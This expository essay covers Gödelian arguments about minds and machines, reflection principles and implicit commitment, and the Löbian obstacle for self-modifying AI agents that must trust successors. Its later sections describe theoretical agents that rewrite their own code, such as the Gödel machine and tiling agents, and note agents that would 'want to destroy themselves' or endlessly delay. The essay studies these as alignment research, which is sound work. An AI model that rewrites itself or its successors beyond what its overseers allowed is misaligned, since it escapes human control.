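For some systems, evidence about numbers, rather than about the track record of formal systems, supports the consistency of the whole system. PA + R, which is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. Paseau lists the hypothesis among the claims that mathematicians believe very strongly without a proof, and their reasons for believing it are equally good reasons for thinking that PA + R is consistent.

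### Putnam's argument about proof

Putnam objected to Lucas's kind of argument in 1960, but he later looked for a Gödelian argument of his own that would also cover support weaker than proof. He had proposed in the early 1960s that the mind is a Turing machine, a view known as functionalism, though by the 1980s he was arguing against it.

One of his arguments, from the 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, is still only about proof. Suppose that a program P proves exactly what people could prove. Some of its theorems state that a certain program gives an output for every whole number. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be the functions that those programs compute, in the order in which P proves the theorems. Define a new function d by

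d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

For example, if f₀(n) = 5, f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n², then d(0) = 6, d(1) = 3 and d(2) = 5. The function d differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on down the list. The contradiction takes five steps:

1. A program can compute d(n) by running P until it has found fₙ, computing fₙ(n) and adding 1.
2. If P is sound, every function on the list has a value for every number, so d does too.
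3. If people could prove that P is sound, they could therefore prove that the program for d always gives an output.
4. P proves whatever people can prove, so d is on the list. Call it fⱼ.
5. Then d(j) = fⱼ(j) + 1 = d(j) + 1, which is impossible.

If P is sound and captures all of human proof ability, people therefore cannot prove that P is sound. As Buechner points out, they can still have good evidence that it is. Strong evidence that P is sound is also strong evidence that d always has a value. But the list contains only functions for which P has a proof of this, so d need not be on the list, and step 4 fails.

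Buechner adds that no other science demands certainty. If a psychologist claimed to have found the program the human mind runs, her colleagues would want good evidence, as they would for any theory. They would not normally ask for a proof that the program is consistent.

### The argument of "Reflexive Reflections"

*Reflexive reflections* (Putnam, 1985) had already tried to extend Gödel's reasoning to evidence of every kind. In its argument, P is a program that describes all justified belief. Given a sentence and a body of evidence, P accepts the sentence if the evidence justifies believing it. Otherwise P may reject the sentence or run forever. P "settles" a sentence if there is evidence on which it accepts the sentence or its negation.

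Putnam then considers the sentence "no evidence justifies accepting this sentence". Bodies of evidence can have code numbers, just as proofs do, so the construction from Löb's proof produces an arithmetical sentence C that is equivalent to "P does not accept C on any evidence". Following Buechner's account, the argument continues:

1. If P accepts C on some evidence, then C is false, and P has accepted a mathematical falsehood.
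2. Suppose that P accepts "not C" on some evidence. If P also accepts C on some evidence, step 1 applies. If it does not, C is true, and "not C" is the falsehood that P has accepted.
3. P therefore accepts a mathematical falsehood if it settles C either way. Putnam concludes that we may accept P as a description of justified belief only if we are justified in believing that P does not settle C.
4. Suppose that we are justified in accepting P. By step 3, we are justified in believing that P does not settle C. But then P does not accept C on any evidence, which is what C states. So we are justified in believing C.
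5. P describes all justified belief, so P accepts C on our evidence. P therefore settles C after all, and C is false.

The argument does not assume that people can do anything machines cannot, and it holds no matter how long P is. If P did describe our standards of justification, we could never be justified by those standards in accepting that it did.

In a footnote, Putnam also covers probabilistic theories of evidence by replacing "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P does not give D a probability above 0.5 on any evidence".

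Suppose a woman is 70 per cent confident that P describes her standards. The condition in step 3 now requires her to be more than 50 per cent confident in D, say 60 per cent. If she knows this about herself, she can work out that if P describes her standards, then P gives D a probability of 0.6, so D is false. Since D and the claim that P describes her standards cannot both be true, her probabilities for them should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.3. Weakening the requirement from certainty to "more likely than not" therefore does not avoid the argument.

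### Whether arithmetic can express "justified"

Buechner doubts that anyone can translate "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified" into arithmetic, as Putnam's argument seems to require. The mathematical theory of learning has precise versions of the first two, but they may not cover everything people mean by the words. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) review an earlier book by Buechner in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, and report that he tried several ways to formalize justification that would preserve Putnam's inference, but none seemed viable.

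This objection does not affect the construction of C. If P is a program, arithmetic can express "P accepts this sentence on that evidence", just as it can express anything else a program does. The real doubt is whether any program accepts exactly the sentences that evidence justifies. Putnam would have welcomed that doubt, since he wanted to show that nobody could formalize human reasoning.

Putnam gave other reasons for the same view in his Gifford Lecture *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*. One uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as Putnam knew, nobody who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A simple rule of induction would predict that an Inuit speaker who walked in would lose the language. Goodman argued that this prediction conflicts with a better-supported regularity, that people do not lose a language by entering a new place. Putnam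 replied that even a child knows this without having counted the cases in favour of either regularity.

Language models now handle such examples easily, although nobody has written down the rules they follow. So a program can make many sensible inductive judgments, but P would have to accept every sentence that evidence justifies and no others. If there is no such program, Putnam's argument does not apply, and people have no complete theory of their own standards to certify.

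### The paradox of the knower

A similar argument about knowledge leads to an outright contradiction. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, derived it from the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test on a day that the students cannot know in advance. In the version that Buechner gives, K applies to the code numbers of sentences and means "is known". There are four assumptions:

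1. If Kα, then α.
2. Kα, if α is an axiom of elementary logic.
3. If K(α → β) and Kα, then Kβ.
4. K(Kα → α).

Let δ again be a sentence equivalent to ¬Kδ. As before, the first assumption implies ¬Kδ, so δ is true. By the fourth assumption, the reasoner knows that Kδ implies δ. If she also knows the arithmetic that makes δ equivalent to ¬Kδ, the second and third assumptions let her reach the same conclusion, so she knows δ. This contradicts ¬Kδ. With a slightly more complicated δ, we need not assume that she knows any arithmetic. This derivation relies on the reasoner knowing that her own knowledge is true, whereas the earlier one assumed that she can know whatever she has proved.

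Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* argues that the paradox threatens many ordinary notions, including the notion of all truth, when people apply them without restriction. Dean's *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic* (2014) looks for a solution in the difference between "t is a proof of φ" and "there is a proof of φ". It rejects the unrestricted rule that whatever one has derived is provable, because that rule hides an invalid principle about how these two kinds of statement interact. Buechner mentions related logics, in which every claim of justification specifies the justification, and leaves open whether a paradox of this kind arises in them.

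The assumptions are much less plausible if K means "some evidence justifies believing". The first fails because justified beliefs can be false. The third can fail because one body of evidence may justify believing α, and another may justify believing "if α then β", while the two together justify neither. The fourth requires the reasoner to be justified in believing that her evidence never misleads her, and hardly anyone believes that inductive evidence never misleads them.

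### Justified belief in a mathematical falsehood

Step 3 of Putnam's argument has a similar effect to the first and fourth assumptions, although the argument does not use all four. This step requires that correct standards of justification never lead to a false mathematical belief, whatever the evidence. Unlike proof from true axioms, inductive evidence does not meet this requirement.

In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. Someone who had checked every limit up to 900 million would have been justified in believing the conjecture, although it is false. A program that correctly described inductive standards would accept the conjecture on that evidence.

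The same could happen with C. C is just a very long sentence of arithmetic to someone who does not know that P describes her own standards. If a normally reliable logician told her that it was true, she could be justified in believing it. P would then accept C on that evidence, and C would be false. This would be an ordinary justified mistake, not a contradiction. When she discovered the mistake, she could become justified in believing "not C", which is true.

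The probabilistic version has the same weakness. The woman who is 70 per cent confident that P describes her standards could be only 30 per cent confident in D. She would then think it likely that some misleading evidence would make her more than 50 per cent confident in D. Her probabilities add up to 1, so they are compatible.

Putnam's argument therefore implies that a reasoner cannot be justified, by her own standards, in accepting a theory of those standards as both complete and correct. "Correct" here means that the standards never support a mathematical falsehood. She can still accept a theory that covers only some of her standards, or one that covers all of them but allows that they may support a falsehood.

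### Buechner's dilemma

Buechner gives a more general reply. Either some methods of inquiry escape Gödelian limits, or none do. If some do, people can use them to support the claim that P is consistent. A machine could use them too, so the argument would not distinguish people from machines. Buechner calls this "Kreisel's way out".

In his 1988 book, Putnam seems to choose the other option and apply the limits to all our means of reasoning. Buechner replies that the limits would then also apply to the reasoning behind Putnam's argument, a problem Hensel and Miłkowski summarize as "Putnam’s proof succeeds if and only if Putnam’s proof fails." Buechner argues that nobody could then prove that any method of inquiry was consistent. For all anyone knew, each method might support both a claim and its opposite, so no claim would be justified, including Putnam's.

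The second half of this dilemma is not convincing. It depends on inferring a lack of justification from the lack of a consistency proof, an inference Buechner criticizes elsewhere in the same paper. If that inference were valid, no theorem of PA would have been justified before Gentzen's proof in 1936, and Gentzen's own methods would have needed a consistency proof too.

Buechner anticipates the comparison with PA and answers that hardly any mathematician doubts PA and that Gentzen's proof supports it, while nobody knows what P would look like. That is a good reason to withhold trust from an unfamiliar program, but not to distrust the familiar methods that the program is supposed to describe. People were justified in using arithmetic and statistics long before anyone thought of writing P.

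The dilemma has more force against the stronger claim that we cannot establish the consistency of our methods "with any degree of credibility", which is how Hensel and Miłkowski interpret Putnam. If our methods deserved no trust at all, neither would Putnam's argument. But the stronger claim does not follow from Gödel's theorem or from the argument about C.

Buechner also argues that Putnam's position requires an impossible search, because Putnam would have to show that every method that might support P is either subject to Gödel's theorems or unjustified. There are infinitely many methods, and one that looks unjustified by itself might gain support from another, which might depend on a third. Buechner calculates that no program could complete the search. But a general argument can cover infinitely many cases without examining each one, as Gödel's theorem does for every consistent formal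 system with enough arithmetic. Putnam was right to look for a general argument, but the one he found depends on an unreasonable demand in step 3.

### A machine that assesses its own judgment

Suppose an AI system runs a program M, which takes a sentence and some evidence and returns a probability. Its engineers give it M's code, which it uses to construct a sentence D that is equivalent to "M does not give D a probability above 0.5 on any evidence". If M ever gives D more than 0.5, then D is false and M is wrong about it on that evidence. If M never does, then D is true, and M is either wrong about it on some evidence or at best undecided, always giving it exactly 0.5. A certificate stating that M always judges arithmetical sentences correctly would therefore be false, whoever issued it.

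A claim about a particular ability avoids this problem. M might have good evidence that it is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers. D is not a multiplication problem, so it is not a counterexample. The evidence could still be misleading, for example if the test problems were unusually easy, but that possibility does not make M's belief unjustified. The claim could also cover a broad range of arithmetical questions that includes D, because a claim of reliability allows for some wrong answers.

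M can support claims about many of its abilities in this way, but the support for one ability will usually depend on others. For example, if M checks its multiplication against a calculator, it relies on its ability to read the display. It could test its reading separately by comparing its results with a person's, but any test of all its abilities at once would have to use some of the abilities being tested.

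## Adding one's own soundness as a new assumption

A reasoner who must rely on her own methods can state that reliance as an assumption. PA cannot prove Con(PA), but anyone who trusts PA can add Con(PA) to it as an axiom. The larger system, PA + Con(PA), can prove the Gödel sentence of PA. It cannot prove its own consistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to it too. Adding Con(PA + Con(PA)) gives a third system with the same limit.

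### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

Con(PA) is the weakest of the statements that logicians use to express trust in PA. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, compares it with three others:

| Added to PA | What it states | Something it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | PA does not prove 0 = 1 | The Gödel sentence of PA |
| Local reflection | For each sentence φ, a separate axiom □φ → φ | PA + Con(PA) is consistent |
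| Uniform reflection | For each property, an axiom stating that every number has the property if PA proves that it does | Every Goodstein sequence reaches zero |
| Global reflection | A single axiom stating that every sentence PA proves is true | Nothing PA proves is false |

Local reflection includes Con(PA), which is the axiom for the sentence 0 = 1. The axiom for ¬Con(PA) is that if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) is true. Together, the two axioms imply that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The second axiom therefore adds something new, because PA + Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency.

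Goodstein's theorem shows the difference between local and uniform reflection. PA proves separately for each starting number that its Goodstein sequence reaches zero. PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. Uniform reflection then yields the general theorem in one step. Local reflection has a different axiom for each starting number, and a proof can use only finitely many of them.

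Adding local reflection to PA does not make Goodstein's theorem provable. If PA proves φ, then it already proves the axiom □φ → φ. If PA does not prove φ, the axiom follows from the true Π1 sentence "PA does not prove φ". Anything provable in PA with local reflection is therefore provable in PA with true Π1 sentences added, and PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem even with all of those sentences as axioms.

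PA cannot define truth, so global reflection needs a new predicate, "true", with its own axioms. How much global reflection proves depends on those axioms.

### An agent that adopts reflection for PA

Suppose an agent reasons in PA and learns from a trusted message that PA proves a certain bridge design safe. The message does not include the proof. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot infer that the design is safe unless it can prove this without the message. It then adopts uniform reflection for PA, giving it a new system, PA⁺.

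The agent can now act on the message and prove Goodstein's theorem, neither of which it could do before. It still cannot prove Con(PA⁺). If a second message reports that PA⁺ proves another design safe, the agent cannot act on it, just as it could not act on the first message before it adopted reflection. It can vouch for a successor that reasons in PA, a weaker system than its own, but not for one that reasons as it now does.

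### Turing's sequences of systems

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated without end. Stage 0 is PA, and each later stage adds local reflection for the stage before it. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds reflection for stage ω. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem of some version of stage ω + 1.

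The Riemann hypothesis can be stated as a Π1 sentence, but this did not provide a way to prove it long before 2026. The difficulty is in the words "some version". To state that a system is sound, one has to describe its axioms, and different descriptions can pick out the same axioms. For example, one could use the description "the usual axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if any number fails the Riemann test". The hypothesis is true, so no number fails, and the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the system *under this description* is consistent immediately implies the hypothesis, because otherwise 0 = 1 would be an axiom. Anyone could have written this description decades ago, but knowing that it described PA required knowing that the hypothesis was true.

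This trick doesn't work at Turing's finite stages, because their descriptions are fixed. Stage ω, however, needs a program that lists the earlier stages, and that program can include the condition. If some number fails the test, the program lists stage ω + 1 in place of a finite stage. Stage ω would then include a statement of its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. PA can prove that a failing number would make stage ω inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 proves that stage ω is consistent, so it also proves that no number fails the test.

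### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that longer sequences would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962, Solomon Feferman proved that this fails for local reflection, which adds only consequences of true Π1 sentences however often one repeats it, for the reason given above. He also proved that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection, where every true arithmetical sentence is a theorem at some stage of some sequence that starts from PA.

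The sequences need not be very long. Pakhomov and colleagues show that length ω + 1 is enough for any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a certain computable test".

Their proof also shows what a reasoner would have to know to use the theorem. A program takes a sentence φ and builds a tree whose branches are attempts to refute it. A branch that never ends would be a successful refutation. The program then orders the tree's points, placing each point above all the points that continue it. If φ is true, every branch ends and the order is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. Repeating uniform reflection along this order then leads to a proof of φ. If φ is false, the order has an infinite descending sequence, so some stages rest on lower stages, which rest on still lower ones, without ever reaching PA.

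To trust the result, a reasoner therefore has to know that the order is a well-ordering, which is equivalent to φ itself. No program can recognize all and only the descriptions that give well-orderings. Feferman also found single paths through a standard system of such descriptions along which repeated reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths, and that Feferman stressed how little these results therefore imply about what people can know.

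### How far a person or a machine can go

A program can carry out any of these sequences once somebody gives it a description of the ordering. It can add Gödel sentences through all the finite stages, through stage ω and far beyond. A person following the same description has no advantage over it. Both have to stop when they run out of descriptions they have reason to trust.

Lucas relied on human ingenuity to supply new descriptions. If people could recognize every good one, Feferman's theorem would allow them to prove every truth of arithmetic, but nobody has shown that they can do this. If they can recognize only some, some program may recognize the same ones. Shapiro's 1998 paper on the step from a system to its Gödel sentence concluded that a mechanist can still hold that some program lists all the arithmetic a person can produce. Kashtan (2020) quotes Shapiro's verdict that no plausible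 mechanist thesis is "sufficiently precise to be undermined by the incompleteness theorems". The imprecision comes from the idealizations. Until someone says which orderings an ideal person can recognize, the question of how much arithmetic she can prove has no definite answer.

### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

Feferman wrote in 1962 that a reflection principle differs from an arbitrary new axiom because it expresses "a certain trust" in the old ones. He later held that anyone who accepts a system ought to accept reflection for it on the same grounds, a view philosophers call the implicit commitment thesis. The thesis is appealing because someone who sincerely asserts whatever PA proves, but has no opinion on whether PA proves 0 = 1, seems not to have thought about what she is doing. Adding reflection is also safe when every theorem of the original system is true,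 because every reflection axiom for it is then true as well.

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that some people have good reasons to accept a system and nothing beyond it. His main example is the philosopher William Tait's finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite objects that she can construct step by step. Tait argued that her mathematics coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a system with much less induction than PA. Uniform reflection would give her all the induction she rejects. Suppose that 0 has some property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. For any given m, ordinary logic derives in m steps that m has the property. A weak arithmetic can confirm that such a derivation exists for every m, and reflection then implies that every number has the property. So a finitist who adopts reflection, even just for pure logic, ends up accepting PA.

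Dean calls a system "epistemically stable" if there is a coherent reason to accept it that does not oblige anyone to accept more. He thinks PA may be stable too, for people who regard it as a complete account of finite mathematics. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to an induction principle for an infinite ordering called ε₀, and these people could reasonably see that principle as part of a different subject.

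Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza look for a middle position in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*. They argue that everyone who accepts a system is committed to a fixed "semantic core", and that any further commitments depend on their reasons for accepting it. The core adds a truth predicate that behaves as expected (for example, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not) and the statement that all the system's mathematical axioms are true. Adding the core to PA does not make any new arithmetical sentences provable.

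The core proves that inferring B from A and "if A then B" never leads from truth to falsehood, but it cannot prove that every theorem of PA is true. Proving that would require induction on the length of proofs, and the core does not allow induction for properties defined using "true". A finitist can therefore accept the core without giving up her position. But the core is too weak for an agent that wants to rely on proofs it has not seen, because it does not even imply Con(PA).

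Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, defend the stronger thesis using two principles:

1. Someone who justifiably believes a system is also committed to whatever another system commits her to, if a simple procedure turns each of that system's proofs into a proof in hers.
2. If a weak arithmetic proves that φ(n) is an axiom of her system for every number n, she is committed to "every n has φ".

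Either principle alone can hold without adding new theorems to PA, but together they imply uniform reflection. For a sentence φ, let θ(n) be "if n codes a PA proof of φ, then φ". PA proves θ(n) for each n, as Gödel observed, and a simple procedure writes out the proofs. By the first principle, someone who believes PA is committed to whatever follows from believing a system that has all the sentences θ(n) as axioms. By the second, she is committed to "θ(n) for every n", which means that if PA proves φ, then φ. The same argument works for properties of numbers.

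Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no system is stable in Dean's sense, because anyone with a reason to believe a system must know what counts as one of its axioms. They think a finitist could avoid this conclusion only by using each principle of PRA as she needs it, without ever considering PRA as a whole. An AI agent whose axioms are listed in its source code could hardly claim to do the same.

The argument is valid, but its second principle already moves from each case to all cases, and a cautious finitist would question that step. Being committed to a claim also does not make it correct. For example, these principles commit anyone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) to a contradiction. This is a good reason for her to give the system up, but she may not notice the contradiction.

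### Horsten's argument from reliance

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean that nobody has to accept reflection. He argues that a person may nevertheless come to know that PA is consistent without having any justification for that particular claim. He describes a mathematician who believes PA's axioms, with good reason, and has never thought about consistency:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
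2. She realizes that if she ever derived a contradiction, she would have to give up some of PA. She can now either become less confident in PA or believe that it is consistent. If she remains fully confident, the rational choice is to believe it.
3. She works out that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses this belief.

The new belief enters at step 2, and she has no separate argument for it. Horsten says she is *entitled* to it, in the philosopher Crispin Wright's sense of the term. Roughly, people are entitled to rely on something their inquiry presupposes if they have no sufficient reason to doubt it and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure.

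Her entitlement depends on how good her reasons for PA were. Horsten contrasts her with someone who believes everything a guru says only because he assumes the guru is holy. When this person notices that he relies on the guru, he may come to believe that the guru is reliable, but he is not entitled to that belief. Entitlement can also fail to arise in respectable cases. Horsten knows mathematicians who, when they realize they rely on the consistency of ZFC, would rather hold its axioms a little less firmly.

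Halbach writes that he would not accept this "trick" in a logic exam in place of a proof of soundness. Logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic, and a careful proof can reveal them. He also points to PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but becomes inconsistent if its own consistency statement is added. Horsten's argument does not strictly cover this system, because he assumes that the starting axioms are true and that the mathematician has good reasons for them. But she cannot check that the axioms are true just by reflecting on what she believes, since she could follow the three steps equally well from false axioms.

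The proof that Halbach has in mind shows that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. Philosophers also disagree about whether it can give anyone a *new* reason to trust the system. In *Soundness arguments and transmission*, Zicchetti (2023) connects this question with a debate about perception. Liberals hold that seeing a hand can justify believing that there is a hand without prior justification for trusting one's eyes, and conservatives disagree. The soundness proof can support its conclusion on the liberal view but not on the conservative one, because there a person would already need a reason to trust the system before she could use the proof.

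### Mathematics as a set of open-ended schemes

In a 2009 paper, *Gödel, Nagel, Minds, and Machines*, Feferman proposed a position between mechanism and its rejection. He suggested that mathematical thought follows a limited number of axiom schemes and rules, as a mechanist would expect, but that these are not tied to a fixed language. Induction is the standard example. In PA, it applies only to properties that the language of arithmetic can express. On Feferman's view, people who learn induction learn to apply it to any definite property of numbers they come to understand.

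Open-ended induction offers a different explanation of how trust in PA leads to trust in its soundness. Suppose someone learns the predicate "true" for arithmetical sentences, with the rules in the semantic core. If her induction scheme is open-ended, it also applies to the new predicate. She can then argue by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true, and Con(PA) follows. As Nicolai and Piazza observe, she and a person who stops at PA may agree about truth and disagree only about how far induction extends.

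A program can use open-ended schemes too, by applying induction to any new vocabulary its users supply. For any given vocabulary, the program corresponds to a single formal system, which does not prove its own consistency. The schemes do not determine which vocabulary comes next, so they do not fix a single formal system for the whole process. They also do not prevent bad additions, such as a truth predicate whose rules lead to the liar paradox.

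### When the assumption is reasonable

Adopting Con(T) or reflection for T as an axiom expresses trust in T but does not certify its reliability. The new axiom's only support within the larger system is the axiom itself, and a reasoner can adopt it whether or not T is trustworthy.

Such trust is reasonable when the reasoner has good grounds for believing that T's axioms are true, not merely that they have caused no trouble so far. She also has to know that the description of T in the new axiom matches the axioms she actually uses. The example of the Riemann hypothesis shows that checking this can be as hard as any open problem. She should be ready to withdraw the assumption if T turns out to prove something false.

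An AI prover that outputs only what a checker for PA has accepted could meet these conditions about as well as a mathematician does. It could adopt reflection for PA based on the usual reasons for believing PA's axioms, though it would still rely on the checker. A neural network that adopts the principle "whatever I output is true" has no such reasons. Unless it has separate evidence that its outputs are correct, it is in the same position as the guru's follower.

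## Why trusting a successor is hard, and what has been tried

An agent that adopts reflection for PA still cannot trust a successor that reasons in the agent's own, stronger system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. They studied agents that "tile", meaning each builds a successor like itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own. The Löbian obstacle is that Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving this about a successor with the same logic.

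### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a program controls the valves of a dam. It reasons in a system T, and its goal G is that the dam never overflows. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. Its engineers offer it a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T, but searches for proofs much faster. Installing the successor is an action too, so the controller needs a proof that it achieves G. It might try to reason as follows:

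1. If I install the successor, it will take some action c.
2. It takes c only if it has found a proof in T of "if the successor does c, then G".
3. So T proves "if the successor does c, then G".
4. So if the successor does c, then G.
5. So if I install the successor, then G.

The controller can establish the first three lines by reading the successor's code. Line 4 needs a reflection principle for T, because it goes from "T proves this" to "this is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves the principle for a given action c only if T already proves that c achieves G. The controller would therefore have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, including opening all the valves at once.

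If the controller could predict what the successor would do, it could check that one action and would not need line 4. But a successor is most useful when it finds actions its predecessor would not have found. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that a theory of trust allow for successors whose choices the predecessor cannot predict.

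Keeping the old controller does not avoid the problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat leaving one's code unchanged as an action that produces an identical successor. An agent that must prove its future conduct safe cannot do so even if it changes nothing. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, points out that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would therefore want to destroy themselves.

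Fallenstein and Soares study a more flexible agent. It has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Its designers believe that whatever T proves is true, so they can easily see that the agent does at least as well as the default. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design, because T does not prove that its own theorems are true.

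The same obstacle affects the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot approve a rewrite that keeps the same proof system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on as before, because it cannot prove that its current proof system is consistent. If that system were inconsistent, the machine might "prove" that the best possible action is best and so take it by luck.

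### Three agents with weaker and weaker theories

The simplest escape is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T1 be PA, let T2 be T1 with uniform reflection for T1 added, and let T3 be T2 with uniform reflection for T2 added. Three agents can then succeed one another:

- Agent 3 reasons in T3. It proves that whatever T2 proves is true, so line 4 holds for a successor that acts on proofs in T2. It builds agent 2.
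- Agent 2 reasons in T2. It proves that whatever T1 proves is true, and builds agent 1.
- Agent 1 reasons in PA. It cannot prove the reflection principle for PA, so it cannot build another agent that reasons in PA.

Each successor can prove less than its predecessor. Agent 3 can prove that T2 is consistent, but agent 2 cannot. Agent 2 can still prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but agent 1 cannot. If a valve were set to open when such a sequence reached zero, agent 2 could rely on it to open for every starting number, but agent 1 would refuse to.

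Fallenstein and Soares consider a longer chain, which starts seven steps above ZFC and allows seven rewrites. Starting at an infinite stage also allows only finitely many rewrites. An agent at stage ω must choose a successor at some finite stage, such as one million, and the chain then ends after at most that many further steps.

An agent can also start from PA and give its successor only finitely many of PA's axioms. PA proves the reflection principle for any finite set of its own axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC similarly proves any finite set of its axioms consistent. A successor with the first million axioms of PA could probably prove everything a dam controller needs. But it could not justify trusting another agent with the same million axioms, so in this chain, too, each successor must be weaker than the last.

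A successor can keep all the axioms if the length of its proofs is limited. For any fixed n, PA proves "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ", because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. The agent can therefore trust a successor that ignores all proofs longer than n symbols. However, the successor has to fit its own argument for trusting the next agent into n symbols. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Roughly, suppose a single argument shows, for all large n, that a statement about n is true whenever it has a proof within a certain length limit. If that limit grows fast enough with n, the statement is already provable for all large n. A length limit can therefore justify one handover, but it does not in general allow a series of agents to trust one another under the same limit.

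### The button that nobody presses

A theory that asserts its own soundness as an axiom is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some time, but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its later self will either press it or find a proof that it will still get pressed. The agent takes its later self's proofs to be correct, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and does nothing. Each later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

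An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids this mistake. It cannot prove that its later self's proofs are correct, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents this bad decision as well as many good ones, so any solution has to permit safe handovers without permitting endless delay.

### Theories that never run out

For some goals, the chain of theories need not end. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each theory proves that the next one is right about Π1 sentences. The construction below uses a hypothetical contradiction in ZFC as a countdown clock.

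Let C₀ be PA, and let each later Cₘ₊₁ be Cₘ with Con(Cₘ) added. Tₙ is PA with one additional axiom: "if k is the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then the theory C with index k − n is consistent." In Tₙ, one can prove that Tₙ₊₁ has no false Π1 theorems by considering two cases:

1. Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves the additional axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so every theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is a theorem of ZFC. A consistent system that contains PA has no false Π1 theorems.
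2. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and k is the smallest code of a contradiction. PA can check that k is larger than n. By the axiom of Tₙ, the theory C with index k − n is consistent. That theory already includes everything that Tₙ₊₁ assumes, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and has no false Π1 theorems.

The countdown starts at k and drops by one with each handover. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, no such k exists and the countdown never reaches zero.

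The restriction to Π1 sentences still allows safety goals such as "at every time t, the dam has not yet overflowed". "The button will be pressed at some time" is not a Π1 sentence, so the argument for endless delay fails. But each agent must differ from the one before. An agent that reasons in T₅ can trust a successor that reasons in T₆, but not an exact copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection* objects that such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

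### A parameter for the remaining steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, a construction in which every agent uses the same theory. In a simplified version, the theory T contains PA and a symbol κ for the number of steps left, which is an unspecified whole number. For each property φ, T has the axiom "if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)".

The dam controller now takes an action only if T proves that the dam will not overflow in the next κ steps. Suppose it considers a successor with the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the successor will act only when T proves that the dam is safe for the κ steps that follow. By the axiom, the dam is then safe for at least the first κ − 1 of those steps. The controller can check the current step directly, which brings the total to κ, so it can approve the successor. The successor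 can approve another agent in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker.

T is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition fails. If all of T's theorems are true when κ is some number m, then the new axioms are true when κ is m + 1. The dam is therefore safe for any number of steps, but only someone reasoning outside T can conclude this. T cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the axiom for 0 = 1 would then let it prove its own consistency.

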